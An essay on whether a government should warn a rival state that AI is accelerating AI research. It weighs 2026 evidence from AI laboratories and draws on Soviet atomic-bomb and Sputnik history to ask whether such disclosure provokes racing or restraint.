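# Whether telling a rival state about AI acceleration provokes racing or restraint

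## What a domestic warning is and who might be told

A government may receive evidence that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research in its own country. The evidence would come from the internal records of the companies that build the most capable systems, showing how much of the research the machines now do, how often they succeed, and how quickly each model improves on the last. If the trend holds, the country may pull well ahead of its main rival, but it may also end up with systems that its own engineers cannot control. Officials then have to decide whether to tell the rival government. Some people expect the rival to respond with a crash programme, an attack or more spying. Others think silence is more dangerous, because two governments can hardly agree to hold back from something that only one of them knows is happening. In 2026 the argument is mostly about the United States and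 China.

### The terms

AI acceleration means that AI systems do enough of the work of AI research to speed up its progress. Writers more often say "recursive self-improvement", but they use the phrase loosely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to one that has fully automated the process. AI acceleration falls between the two, since it requires a measurable gain in speed but humans can still run the laboratory.

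A domestic warning is a government's own finding, from evidence inside its borders, that AI acceleration has begun or is close. A company's blog post can supply the evidence, but there is no domestic warning until the government itself reaches that conclusion. Disclosure means deliberately giving the rival state all or part of the warning, in private or in public, which excludes leaks and thefts.

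The rival may respond with catch-up racing, which means adding effort, with less care for safety, to close the lead it has learned of. Analysts usually give that lead in months. A rival already working as hard as it can has little effort to add, however alarming the news. The rival may instead choose restraint, which means holding back development or use that it could otherwise pursue, so a state that goes slowly because it has run out of chips is not showing restraint. Restraint is mutual when both states hold back.

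The most dangerous response is a preventive attack, meaning force or sabotage intended to stop a future shift in power. People often call this preemption, but that term strictly means striking first when an enemy attack is imminent, as when a state destroys bombers while their crews are starting the engines. A state that sabotages a rival's data centres because it expects to be outmatched in three years is acting preventively, even if the rival is not planning an attack. News of AI acceleration concerns future power, so it mainly affects the incentive for preventive attack. That incentive arises because a state that will soon be stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength, which theorists of war call the commitment problem.

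### What a warning could rest on in late 2026

A warning has to show that AI progress has sped up and that AI is a large part of the reason. The speed-up is easier to show. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's index of model capabilities grew 90% faster from April 2024. But the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Human researchers could have produced that speed-up without help from AI.

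Someone has to look inside the companies to find the cause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* pointed out in June 2026 that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Two American companies published internal figures that September.

One was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims that it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, its AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure does not measure the quality of the agents' work. People intervened at least once in more than half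 of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents produced.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead measured how much of its research Claude does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes the resulting R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. In August 2026 Claude had reached AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision, for 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work stood at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. The company built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building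 AI surging?* Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure such automation and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Neither company's figures directly measure how much faster research is going. If AI made half of all research tasks instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI makes the same point about its own numbers, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

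Estimates of the speed are fewer and rougher. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The first detailed outside assessment came on 5 November from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, after Anthropic had given it about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, as the explanation. It guessed that AI's own help accounted for much of the change.

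The August and November findings can both be true because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its current pace with what its pace would be now without AI, while METR compared it with Anthropic's actual pace a year earlier, when AI was already helping somewhat and other conditions were also different. METR also had doubts about its own number. The speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger.

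Experts also disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. Companies often start by asking employees how much AI helps them, but METR warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written about an earlier Anthropic report, that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times more than it did before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that progress would already double if staff worked as though sped up about fivefold. Officials looking at the same survey could therefore conclude either that progress is far from doubling or that it is close.

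### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A doubling of pace is serious, but the fear behind most talk of a warning is of something stronger: AI improves AI, the improved AI does so faster, and the process needs no further input to keep gathering speed. Cunningham and colleagues give the condition for this. They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given level of capability requires), *Ȧ* for the rate at which researchers improve it, and *C* for the capability of the AI. With human labour and computing power held fixed, efficiency accelerates on its own when

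$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term covers how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The product covers the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make more capable models and those models find better algorithms. With invented numbers, if the first term is 0.3 and the two links in the loop are 1.0 and 0.5, the total is 0.3 + (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.8. Each round of improvement then yields a smaller proportional gain than the last, and the process dies out. If the second link is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the total is 1.1, which is above 1.

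They calibrate to real data using Epoch AI's capabilities index. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point gain on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase has been roughly 9% per point since coding agents arrived. They also see ample evidence that this figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. Even then, the acceleration might be brief if AI improved some parts of the research process but had to wait on others, such as experiments that need scarce chips.

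So a government could be right about AI acceleration while the loop was still too weak to sustain itself, or it could notice self-amplification late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. Watching the speed of new releases would then mislead officials in both directions. Companies hold the measurements that would help. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power laboratories use to run AI systems as researchers, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

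The public evidence of late 2026 supports only a modest warning. At least one American company has probably doubled its pace on the kinds of task easiest to measure, and AI is probably much of the reason, but nobody has shown that the process can sustain itself.

It is not clear that any government has gone even that far. The American findings came from companies and from a nonprofit that one of them had invited in. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, tests models on simplified AI research tasks and publishes the trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but these tests measure what models can do and cannot establish that research in Britain has sped up. Some government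 may have reached a finding in secret.

### From silence to a public announcement

Silence is the easiest course because it does not require officials to decide anything. But it does not guarantee secrecy, since Chinese analysts can read the figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish as easily as American analysts can. Silence from Washington withholds only the government's own judgement and whatever the companies have not published.

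A further step is to tell the rival's leaders privately, by letter, telephone or envoy. Few people see the message, and the leaders who receive it can consider their answer without having to look tough in front of their own public. But they have only the word of a government with obvious reasons to exaggerate its strength or to frighten them into slowing down. If the message leaks, both governments have to deal with a public announcement at a time neither chose.

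In a technical briefing, specialists from one government show specialists from the other some of the measurements and explain how they made them. This gives the rival something to check, but it also makes disclosure riskier, because explaining why research has sped up partly shows the rival how to speed up its own. Anthropic has already faced a small version of this problem. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the heavy redactions in METR's November report. He argued that revealing the causes was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A government briefing a rival would face the same tradeoff with much more at stake.

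A public announcement reaches allies, investors, voters and third countries as well as the rival. It is more believable than a private message because it is hard to take back. It also gives hawks in the rival state a text to quote.

These courses can follow one another, and who receives the warning matters as much as how it is worded. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that the channel for AI incidents which the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would probably need dedicated technical staff. Such staff could judge a graph of research speed but could not promise on their government's behalf to slow down.

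### Why a well-meant warning can alarm

Suppose a state moves its best AI systems to a guarded site cut off from the internet, solely to stop spies from stealing them. A rival sees the research become secret, cannot tell whether the aim is protection or dominance, and builds a larger site of its own. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and expands its site. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm.

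Warning a rival and staying silent can each set off the same spiral. A state may intend a warning as a courtesy between powers that share a danger, but its rival may hear a boast or a threat. If the state stays silent and the rival finds out, the rival may see the silence as concealment.

That makes it pointless to ask only whether a rival would race if told, since an untold rival does not stand still. It may find out later, from spies, from published research or from the sudden quality of a new model, or it may never find out. If *p* is the chance that it finds out anyway, the effect of disclosure on racing is:

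*racing if told − [p × racing if it finds out later + (1 − p) × racing if it never finds out]*

Disclosure intensifies the race if the result is positive and eases it if the result is negative. The same sum works for the risk of attack. It also works for the chance of mutual restraint, except that a positive result then means disclosure makes restraint more likely. When *p* is close to 1, the case in which the rival never learns adds almost nothing to the sum, so the result depends on whether hearing the news now from the other government provokes the rival more or less than discovering it later.

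The value of *p* depends on the fact in question. For the claim that AI is speeding up research in American laboratories, it must be close to 1, because the laboratories have published it. For the redacted causes it is lower, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say by how much. The length of the delay also matters. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can either race or pace themselves, meaning they advance no faster than safety work can follow. Pacing is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its newest capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a rival that learns late faces a larger gap than it would have on the day of the warning, and it knows that the other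 government kept quiet while the gap grew.

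## What a rival learns: feasibility, lead, danger and intention

A rival that hears a state's domestic warning learns that AI acceleration can happen (feasibility), how far ahead that state is (lead), that the process threatens everyone (danger) and what the state means to do about it (intention). Some of this information pushes the rival towards racing and some towards restraint. A government may care about only one of these four things when it decides to speak.

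### How a rational rival would respond

Feasibility matters most to a rival that doubted whether a large programme would work. Say the programme costs *c*, would be worth *v* if it succeeded, and has a chance *q* of succeeding. A government that weighs only costs and benefits pays for it when

$$q\,v > c$$

If a project costs 10 and success is worth 30, officials who put the chance of success at 20% calculate an expected value of 6 and stay out. News that another country has succeeded might raise their estimate to 90% and the expected value to 27, so they start. Officials who already put the chance at 50% would have started earlier, so the news would affect them less. In 2026 few governments can doubt that AI helps with AI research, but governments can reasonably doubt that the process will sustain itself. A warning that settled this point would still be important news about feasibility.

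How a rival reacts to learning the size of the lead depends on what it had assumed. If a government feared it was two years behind and learns the gap is six months, it may relax, or it may push harder because catching up now looks possible. If it had assumed six months and learns the gap is two years, catching up through its own research may look hopeless, which makes theft, sabotage or a bargain more attractive. The rival has to judge whether it can catch up before the leader makes its lead permanent.

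A rival that believes in the danger has a selfish reason to be careful, since losing control of its own systems would hurt it whoever was ahead. But the leading state would gain from a rival's caution even if it had invented the danger. A sensible rival therefore discounts the warning unless the leader also gives something up, for example by slowing its own work, or supplies evidence that the rival can test on its own systems. People fear losing control of these systems because the systems are powerful, so a general who reads the warning may be more interested in that power than in the danger.

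Claims about intention are the hardest to believe because they concern future conduct, and leaders can change their minds or lose office. A rival will therefore keep building AI while it listens, and will give more weight to what the other government does than to what it promises.

Telling a rival about AI acceleration is weak evidence of good faith, even though a state planning to exploit its lead might be expected to keep quiet. In *Selective Disclosure*, a study of American defence strategy, Mahnken (2020) recommends that governments sometimes reveal military capabilities to provoke a rival into spending money on a response. His suggestions include hinting at breakthroughs that may not exist and displaying technology that has already reached a dead end. An official in Beijing who knows this literature has good reason to ask whether a warning about AI is a similar trick.

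One sentence can convey all four messages. Imagine that a president writes to a rival: "Our AI systems now do so much of our research that we worry about controlling them, and we would like to talk." The president means to convey danger, but the rival also learns that AI can do much of the research, and can compare that with progress at home to estimate the lead. The rival then has to guess whether "talk" means slowing both countries or keeping one of them behind. No rewording would convey only the danger, because worrying about control implies that the systems work. If the president omits the size of the lead, the rival will wonder why and may assume the worst.

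### How much of it is news

China's government can already read the figures that American companies publish, and its engineers can test any model those companies release against their own. That gives them a rough measure of the lead, but it misses whatever the companies keep for internal use, which only spies or insiders could describe. Researchers openly debate the dangers. But no company can publish what the American government intends to do, so intention is the part of a warning most likely to be new to China and the part China is least able to check.

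A government can influence a rival state by confirming facts already in print. Confirmation would change little if the rival were a single calculating mind, but, as Mahnken points out, each side in a long competition is a collection of bureaucracies with their own preferences and habits. An analyst may have read everything the companies published while the leadership dismisses it as a sales pitch to investors.

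An official endorsement can overcome that dismissal. A government that has inspected the companies' records is not trying to raise money as they are, though it may have other motives. A message between heads of state also reaches people who do not read technical reports. Most importantly, an endorsement helps experts in the rival state whose leaders have ignored them, because they can say that the other government agrees with them. An endorsement could therefore start a crash programme or open negotiations even if it contains no new facts.

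The Soviet response to the American atomic bomb is a good test of this idea. Stalin's own scientists and spies had supplied most of the facts before an American president told him anything.

### Flyorov and the silent journals

Early in 1941 V.A. Maslov, a physicist from Kharkov, urged the Soviet military to work on atomic energy (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Leading Soviet scientists thought the idea impracticable, and the defence authorities decided against a programme, according to the editors' notes to *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel* in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. That October a spy sent Moscow a British report concluding that a uranium bomb was possible within a few years, but the Soviet Union still did not start a programme. The historian David Holloway gives two reasons in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's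 *David Holloway's Interview* (2018): the German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet police and intelligence services, seems to have suspected a trap because his British agents' material was too good.

Georgy Flyorov helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and by 1942 he was serving in the air force. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he searched the physics journals and found that nobody in the United States, Britain or Germany had published anything on nuclear fission for two years. He concluded, without access to secret documents, that all three countries must be working on a bomb.

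Flyorov could draw this conclusion because he knew which physicists should have been publishing. The absence of their papers suggested to him that good physicists took a bomb seriously and that their governments intended to pursue one, but it did not show him how far they had got. He could also have been wrong, since the war had moved physicists everywhere onto other work. His own former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, for example, was protecting ships from magnetic mines.

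Flyorov sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and received no answer. He then wrote to Stalin that once the West had the weapon "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. *Georgy Flerov*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes this passage but says Stalin may never have seen the letter. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013) report in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the Soviet atomic project") that one of Flyorov's appeals did reach Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science on the State Defence Committee, the small group that ran the Soviet war effort. They caution that nobody has established what became of the original letters.

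On 28 September 1942, the committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a bomb or uranium fuel was possible (*On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, 1942, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Holloway connects the order with intelligence about German research, so it is unclear how much credit Flyorov deserves for it. In terms of the inequality above, Stalin was paying a small sum for a better estimate of *q*. According to Dyakov and Gurevich, real work began only in the spring of 1943.

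Kurchatov, who became head of the project, learned from stolen British and American material how large the lead was. In September 1944 he told Beria that foreign countries had assembled scientific and engineering power on an unprecedented scale, and that the Soviet position was "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). Beria sent an instruction to Merkulov, the head of state security, on the same date. Merkulov replied three days later that his service was continuing to gather more detailed information on uranium work abroad (Merkulov 1944, *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People’s Commissar for State Security)*). More spying was an easy response to news of a lead, though the matching dates do not prove that Kurchatov's letter prompted the instruction.

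Beria took over the Soviet atomic project at the end of 1944 and it began to move faster, but it was still small. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, he and Kurchatov asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, which Holloway says included support staff.

### Truman's remark at Potsdam

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. Eight days later, at the Allied conference in Potsdam, President Truman walked over to Stalin after a session and told him about a new weapon. The Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note*, in the American government's published records, states that nobody has found an official record of the conversation. It presents four recollections of it, and Holloway adds two more.

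| Witness | How he knew | How Stalin responded |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Truman | He spoke to Stalin | Was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan |
| James Byrnes, secretary of state | Truman told him | Was glad to hear of the bomb and hoped the Americans would use it |
| William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff | Truman told him | Showed no special interest and hoped the Americans would use it effectively |
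| Winston Churchill | He watched from about five yards away | Seemed delighted; Truman told Churchill that Stalin asked no questions |
| Anthony Eden, British foreign secretary | He stood nearby | Said only "Thank you" |
| Stalin's interpreter | He translated | Nodded and said nothing |

The six accounts are not independent. Byrnes and Leahy were repeating what Truman told them, and Churchill was mostly judging from Stalin's expression. The sources also disagree about who was there. A US Energy Department history on the department's OSTI website says Truman approached Stalin without an interpreter, whereas Churchill remembered interpreters beside both men.

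The disagreement over Truman's own words matters more. In his memoirs he recalled having "casually mentioned" a weapon of unusual destructive force, with no reference to atoms or to any plan for using it. In Byrnes's version, Truman called it a bomb and said that the Americans would use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. Stalin therefore heard a statement of intention if Byrnes was right, but little more than that some powerful new weapon existed if Truman was. Truman certainly could have said more, since in his diary the next day, which DocsTeach (1945) reproduces, he called it "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world".

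Stalin almost certainly understood what Truman was telling him, though Truman wrote on the back of a photograph from the Potsdam conference, now in the Truman Library (1945), that Stalin "didn't realize what I was talking about!" Stalin had signed orders expanding the Soviet project, and his agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July. Holloway thinks this report probably reached Stalin just before the conference, but there is no good evidence of when he learned that the test had succeeded.

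The best evidence that the remark provoked racing comes from the memoirs of Georgy Zhukov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Andrei Gromyko, all in the Soviet delegation. Each recalls Stalin saying something like "we will have to speed up our project". But the memoirs were published long afterwards, when everyone knew that Stalin had sped up the project, and Holloway finds no sign of action at the time. Stalin also kept to his planned date for entering the war against Japan until after Hiroshima, when he moved it forward by 48 hours, so he could act quickly on news about the bomb. Still, Hiroshima came only thirteen days after the remark, and he may have decided at Potsdam to speed up the project but not yet given the order.

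### Hiroshima and the decree of 20 August

The Americans destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Holloway has seen no document showing that Stalin knew they planned to use the bomb on Japan, and he describes the attack as a shock to Moscow. The explosion was also larger than the Soviets had expected. Beria could suspect that a spy's report was disinformation, but the attack proved that the bomb worked. It also showed that the American government was prepared to use it on a city.

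Exactly two weeks later Stalin signed *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), which the Wilson Center Digital Archive gives in full. It created a Special Committee of nine, chaired by Beria, to supervise everything from the search for uranium to the production of a bomb. The committee received its own staff and budget, and a new directorate under it was to run the laboratories and factories. Outsiders needed special permission even to ask about the work. Stalin gave the committee ten days to recommend which institutes and factories the directorate should take over. He also ordered Beria to organise more foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and atomic bombs.

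Dyakov and Gurevich found that Kurchatov had asked Molotov for such a committee in November 1942, so the Soviet leadership took almost three years to carry out its own expert's proposal. By 1951 the project had grown to employ more than 600,000 people, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About 200,000 of them were in Eastern Europe, most of them mining uranium in East Germany.

Hiroshima is therefore the best explanation for the crash programme, and Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates the change to the same moment. The end of the war in Europe must have made the programme easier by freeing people and money, but the modest request of May 1945 suggests that peace alone would not have produced it. Spying had kept a small project alive and given it a design to copy, but after nearly four years of stolen reports Stalin still did not treat the bomb as urgent.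 Holloway could find no sign that Truman's remark affected Soviet orders.

Truman told Stalin so little that the episode hardly tests whether a proper warning would be harmless. Although his remark came from a president, it contained nothing that Kurchatov could have used to win an argument about resources. An American president who told China's leader only that AI was becoming very powerful would probably achieve just as little. A detailed finding that AI acceleration had begun would be much closer to what Kurchatov lacked. A released model might be too, if it were too capable to dismiss, and a rival could react to it without any message from the other government.

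Secrecy did not keep Moscow ignorant of American intentions either. Besides noticing the papers missing from journals, Soviet intelligence knew that American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany assigned to the Soviet zone, and that the head of the American bomb project had ordered the bombing of a uranium plant near Berlin. Holloway says the Soviets understood that the purpose was to keep uranium out of their hands. An AI laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing would give foreign analysts a similar clue that it had something worth hiding.

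Stalin already knew about the bomb, so Truman's vagueness did not conceal it from him, and it did nothing to earn his trust. Holloway believes that Truman should have followed the advice of the Interim Committee, his government's panel on atomic policy, and told Stalin that each country was working on the bomb, that the Americans meant to use it against Japan, and that the two governments had to discuss how to handle it after the war. Holloway thinks Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb, but the weapon might have damaged relations less. Instead, Washington and Moscow had no substantive discussion of the bomb between Hiroshima and the opening of United Nations negotiations in June 1946. Holloway is not confident that candour would have worked. If Truman had acknowledged the bomb but refused to share what he knew, Stalin would probably have taken even a friendly statement as a threat,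 because it would have confirmed that the Americans had something he did not.

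## The argument that disclosure starts a catch-up race

Hiroshima got Kurchatov the crash programme that his own requests had not. People who want a government to keep quiet about AI acceleration fear that a warning would do the same for Chinese AI researchers. Their argument needs five things to be true:

1. The rival government underrates what AI acceleration could do.
2. The warning corrects its estimate.
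3. The new estimate makes it work harder and take less care.
4. It can turn money and political will into more capable AI, although it has fewer advanced chips.
5. The extra racing does more harm than the warning does good.

Some evidence suggests that China's leaders underrate AI acceleration. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work). In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. Chinese policymakers treat AI more like electricity, to be spread through the economy, than like a nuclear weapon. But published plans show what Beijing wants its ministries and provinces to do, and China's leaders may privately expect more than the plans suggest. The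 heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, so the idea is known in Beijing.

A warning can't correct a rival's mistaken view of AI progress if the rival doesn't believe it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that a state which only claims to have a secret capability is likely to be disbelieved. Even a government that believes the warning may not act on it. China's leaders could accept that AI is speeding up American research and still give priority to economic growth and an ageing population, as the AI+ Initiative does. They could also be frightened by the danger and slow down. In some formal models, a competitor gives up when it learns it is far behind.

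Chinese developers have much less capital than American ones and fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. More money would not quickly fix the chip shortage, which makes it harder for China to catch up. But Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise its computing power, so a frightened government could give its best laboratory far more chips without making or buying any. Developers could also skip safety tests, which requires no extra chips. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that governments afraid of American AI might develop and deploy their own more recklessly to keep pace.

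The last claim has to leave out any racing that would have happened without a warning.

Someone who gives each of the first four claims a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together only a 24% chance. That is a reason to doubt confident predictions of a race, but a one-in-four chance of setting off a crash programme in a nuclear-armed state would still worry any government.

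### The announcement that hurried Korolev

An American announcement in 1955 hurried the Soviet satellite effort, as Siddiqi shows in *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* from documents declassified after the Soviet collapse. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, two years later, on 4 October 1957. That launch, which is said to have panicked the United States, is the usual example of a technological shock that starts a race.

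Sergei Korolev, who designed the Soviet Union's long-range missiles, proposed a satellite to his government in May 1954 and won approval for a modest study. On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch small satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme running from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Four days later a Soviet scientist told journalists in Copenhagen that his country could launch one within two years. On 30 August Korolev persuaded the head of the commission that ran the defence industry to let him use a missile to launch a satellite. The same day he told a meeting of scientists that he hoped to begin launching between April and July 1957, before the Geophysical Year began. Siddiqi credits the American announcement for both Korolev's urgency and his timetable.

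This is good evidence that open news of a rival's plans can speed up a programme. The news did not change Korolev's opinion of satellites, but it helped him persuade superiors who had shown little interest. The response required few extra resources, though, because Korolev was already building the missile to carry nuclear warheads. The government treated the satellite as a minor scientific project and took five months to issue a formal decree.

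Siddiqi (2007) considers the US Army's record-breaking Jupiter C missile flight from Florida in September 1956 one of the main catalysts for Sputnik. The Army did not announce the flight, but according to Siddiqi the story leaked to the press within a week. The Soviet designer Korolev received a garbled account and told his government that the Americans had tried and failed to launch a satellite. His own satellite, a laboratory weighing at least a tonne, was behind schedule, so he proposed launching a much simpler one first, which became the 83.6-kilogram Sputnik. He later brought the launch forward by two days because American scientists were due to present a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" in Washington on 6 October. He did not believe the KGB's assurance that no American launch was planned.

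The 1955 announcement therefore supports the argument for silence, but the Jupiter C flight counts against it. The Army said nothing, the news got out anyway, and Korolev believed something more alarming than the truth. He may not have tried hard to check, since belief in an American threat helped him get his satellite.

### What the Americans ignored before October 1957

The Soviet Union published a good deal about Sputnik before launching it. The June 1957 issue of *Radio*, a Soviet magazine for amateurs, said the satellite would transmit on about 20 and 40 megacycles at about one watt. American tracking stations expected 108 megacycles, the frequency agreed for the International Geophysical Year. A declassified article from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, admits that Americans failed to act on the change and perhaps even to notice it (NSA's *Soviet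 Communications Journals as Sources of Intelligence*).

Readers could learn from English-language sources that a Soviet satellite launch was coming. The Space Review's *The Sputnik non-surprise* retraces a 1958 search by the science writer Willy Ley. *Aviation Week* had printed a Soviet professor's fairly accurate estimate of the satellite's size in October 1956. In June 1957 the *New York Times* reported a claim by the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences that the rockets and instruments were ready. On 27 August, Moscow announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental missile, which implied that the Soviets could probably reach orbit. Siddiqi finds that most Americans paid little attention and that the rest dismissed the claim.

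Officials in Washington did notice some of the Soviet warnings. Radio Moscow had forecast a satellite in January 1955, and NASA's *Seeking Government Support for a Satellite Program* mentions the broadcast in its account of the months when top American officials first took the idea of a satellite seriously. The CIA also picked up a Soviet scientist's remarks in August 1957 and thought they might point to an attempt to launch first. But these warnings caused far less reaction than the launch did. The Space Review argues that Americans would have been just as shocked if the Soviet Union had been completely open the day before, because they thought of it as a backward farming country, a view that a magazine article would not have changed.

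A written warning about AI acceleration could fail in the same way. By contrast, anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik's signals, much as outsiders can test a released model for themselves.

### What the Americans did afterwards

President Eisenhower played down the Sputnik launch in public. According to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, he took modest steps in private from 8 October 1957, while Senator Lyndon Johnson planned an investigation that would serve both the country and his career. Larger measures came in 1958. In January Eisenhower asked Congress for well over a billion dollars in extra defence money, much of it for missiles. In February the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run advanced projects, starting with roughly half a billion dollars. NASA, the civilian space agency, opened on 1 October. It was spending nearly $6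 billion a year by 1966, but most of that growth came after the 1961 decision to send people to the moon.

Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which became law on 2 September 1958 and was worth roughly a billion dollars over four years. It authorised 1,000 graduate fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three, according to the text in Teaching Legal History's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958). Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* reports that funding for the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, tripled right after Sputnik.

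Some of these projects predated Sputnik. The Atlas and Polaris missiles were already under development, and in 1947 a presidential commission had called for a large expansion of higher education. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk, Stewart McClure, suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, and its sponsors put "defense" in the title. Like Korolev, these Americans used news from abroad to get money for something they already wanted. A warning about AI would reach ministries, generals and companies in China that already have plans waiting for funds.

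### The missile gap and Gilpatric's speech

After Sputnik, American officials went from underrating Soviet rockets to overrating them. Forecasts in the late 1950s were for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and politicians spoke of a "missile gap". The 1961 intelligence estimate put the number at four, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* takes these figures from a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner. The article argues that the United States rushed to build missiles it did not need for deterrence, and so helped create a world in which a president has minutes to decide how to respond to a warning.

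According to the same article, many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb, although Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. In both cases the racing state overestimated its rival's progress, and accurate information might have calmed it. These cases therefore support disclosure over silence. If Chinese planners already imagine that American laboratories have a secret system that improves itself without human help, an accurate warning that included all the bottlenecks would reassure them. But it is hard to know in advance whether a secretive government is overestimating or underestimating its rival.

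By the autumn of 1961 the Kennedy administration knew that the United States was ahead in missiles, and it decided to say so. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told a business audience in Virginia that the United States could absorb a surprise attack and still hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Mahnken writes that Kennedy called the bluff of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but he now learned that the Americans knew about their lead and would announce it, which made his boasts useless.

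Some historians think the speech humiliated Khrushchev and pushed him to look for a quick remedy, so he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach American cities. On this view, telling a rival how far behind it is can provoke something worse than ordinary racing. Others think he sent the missiles mainly to protect Cuba from an American invasion, or to answer the American missiles in Turkey.

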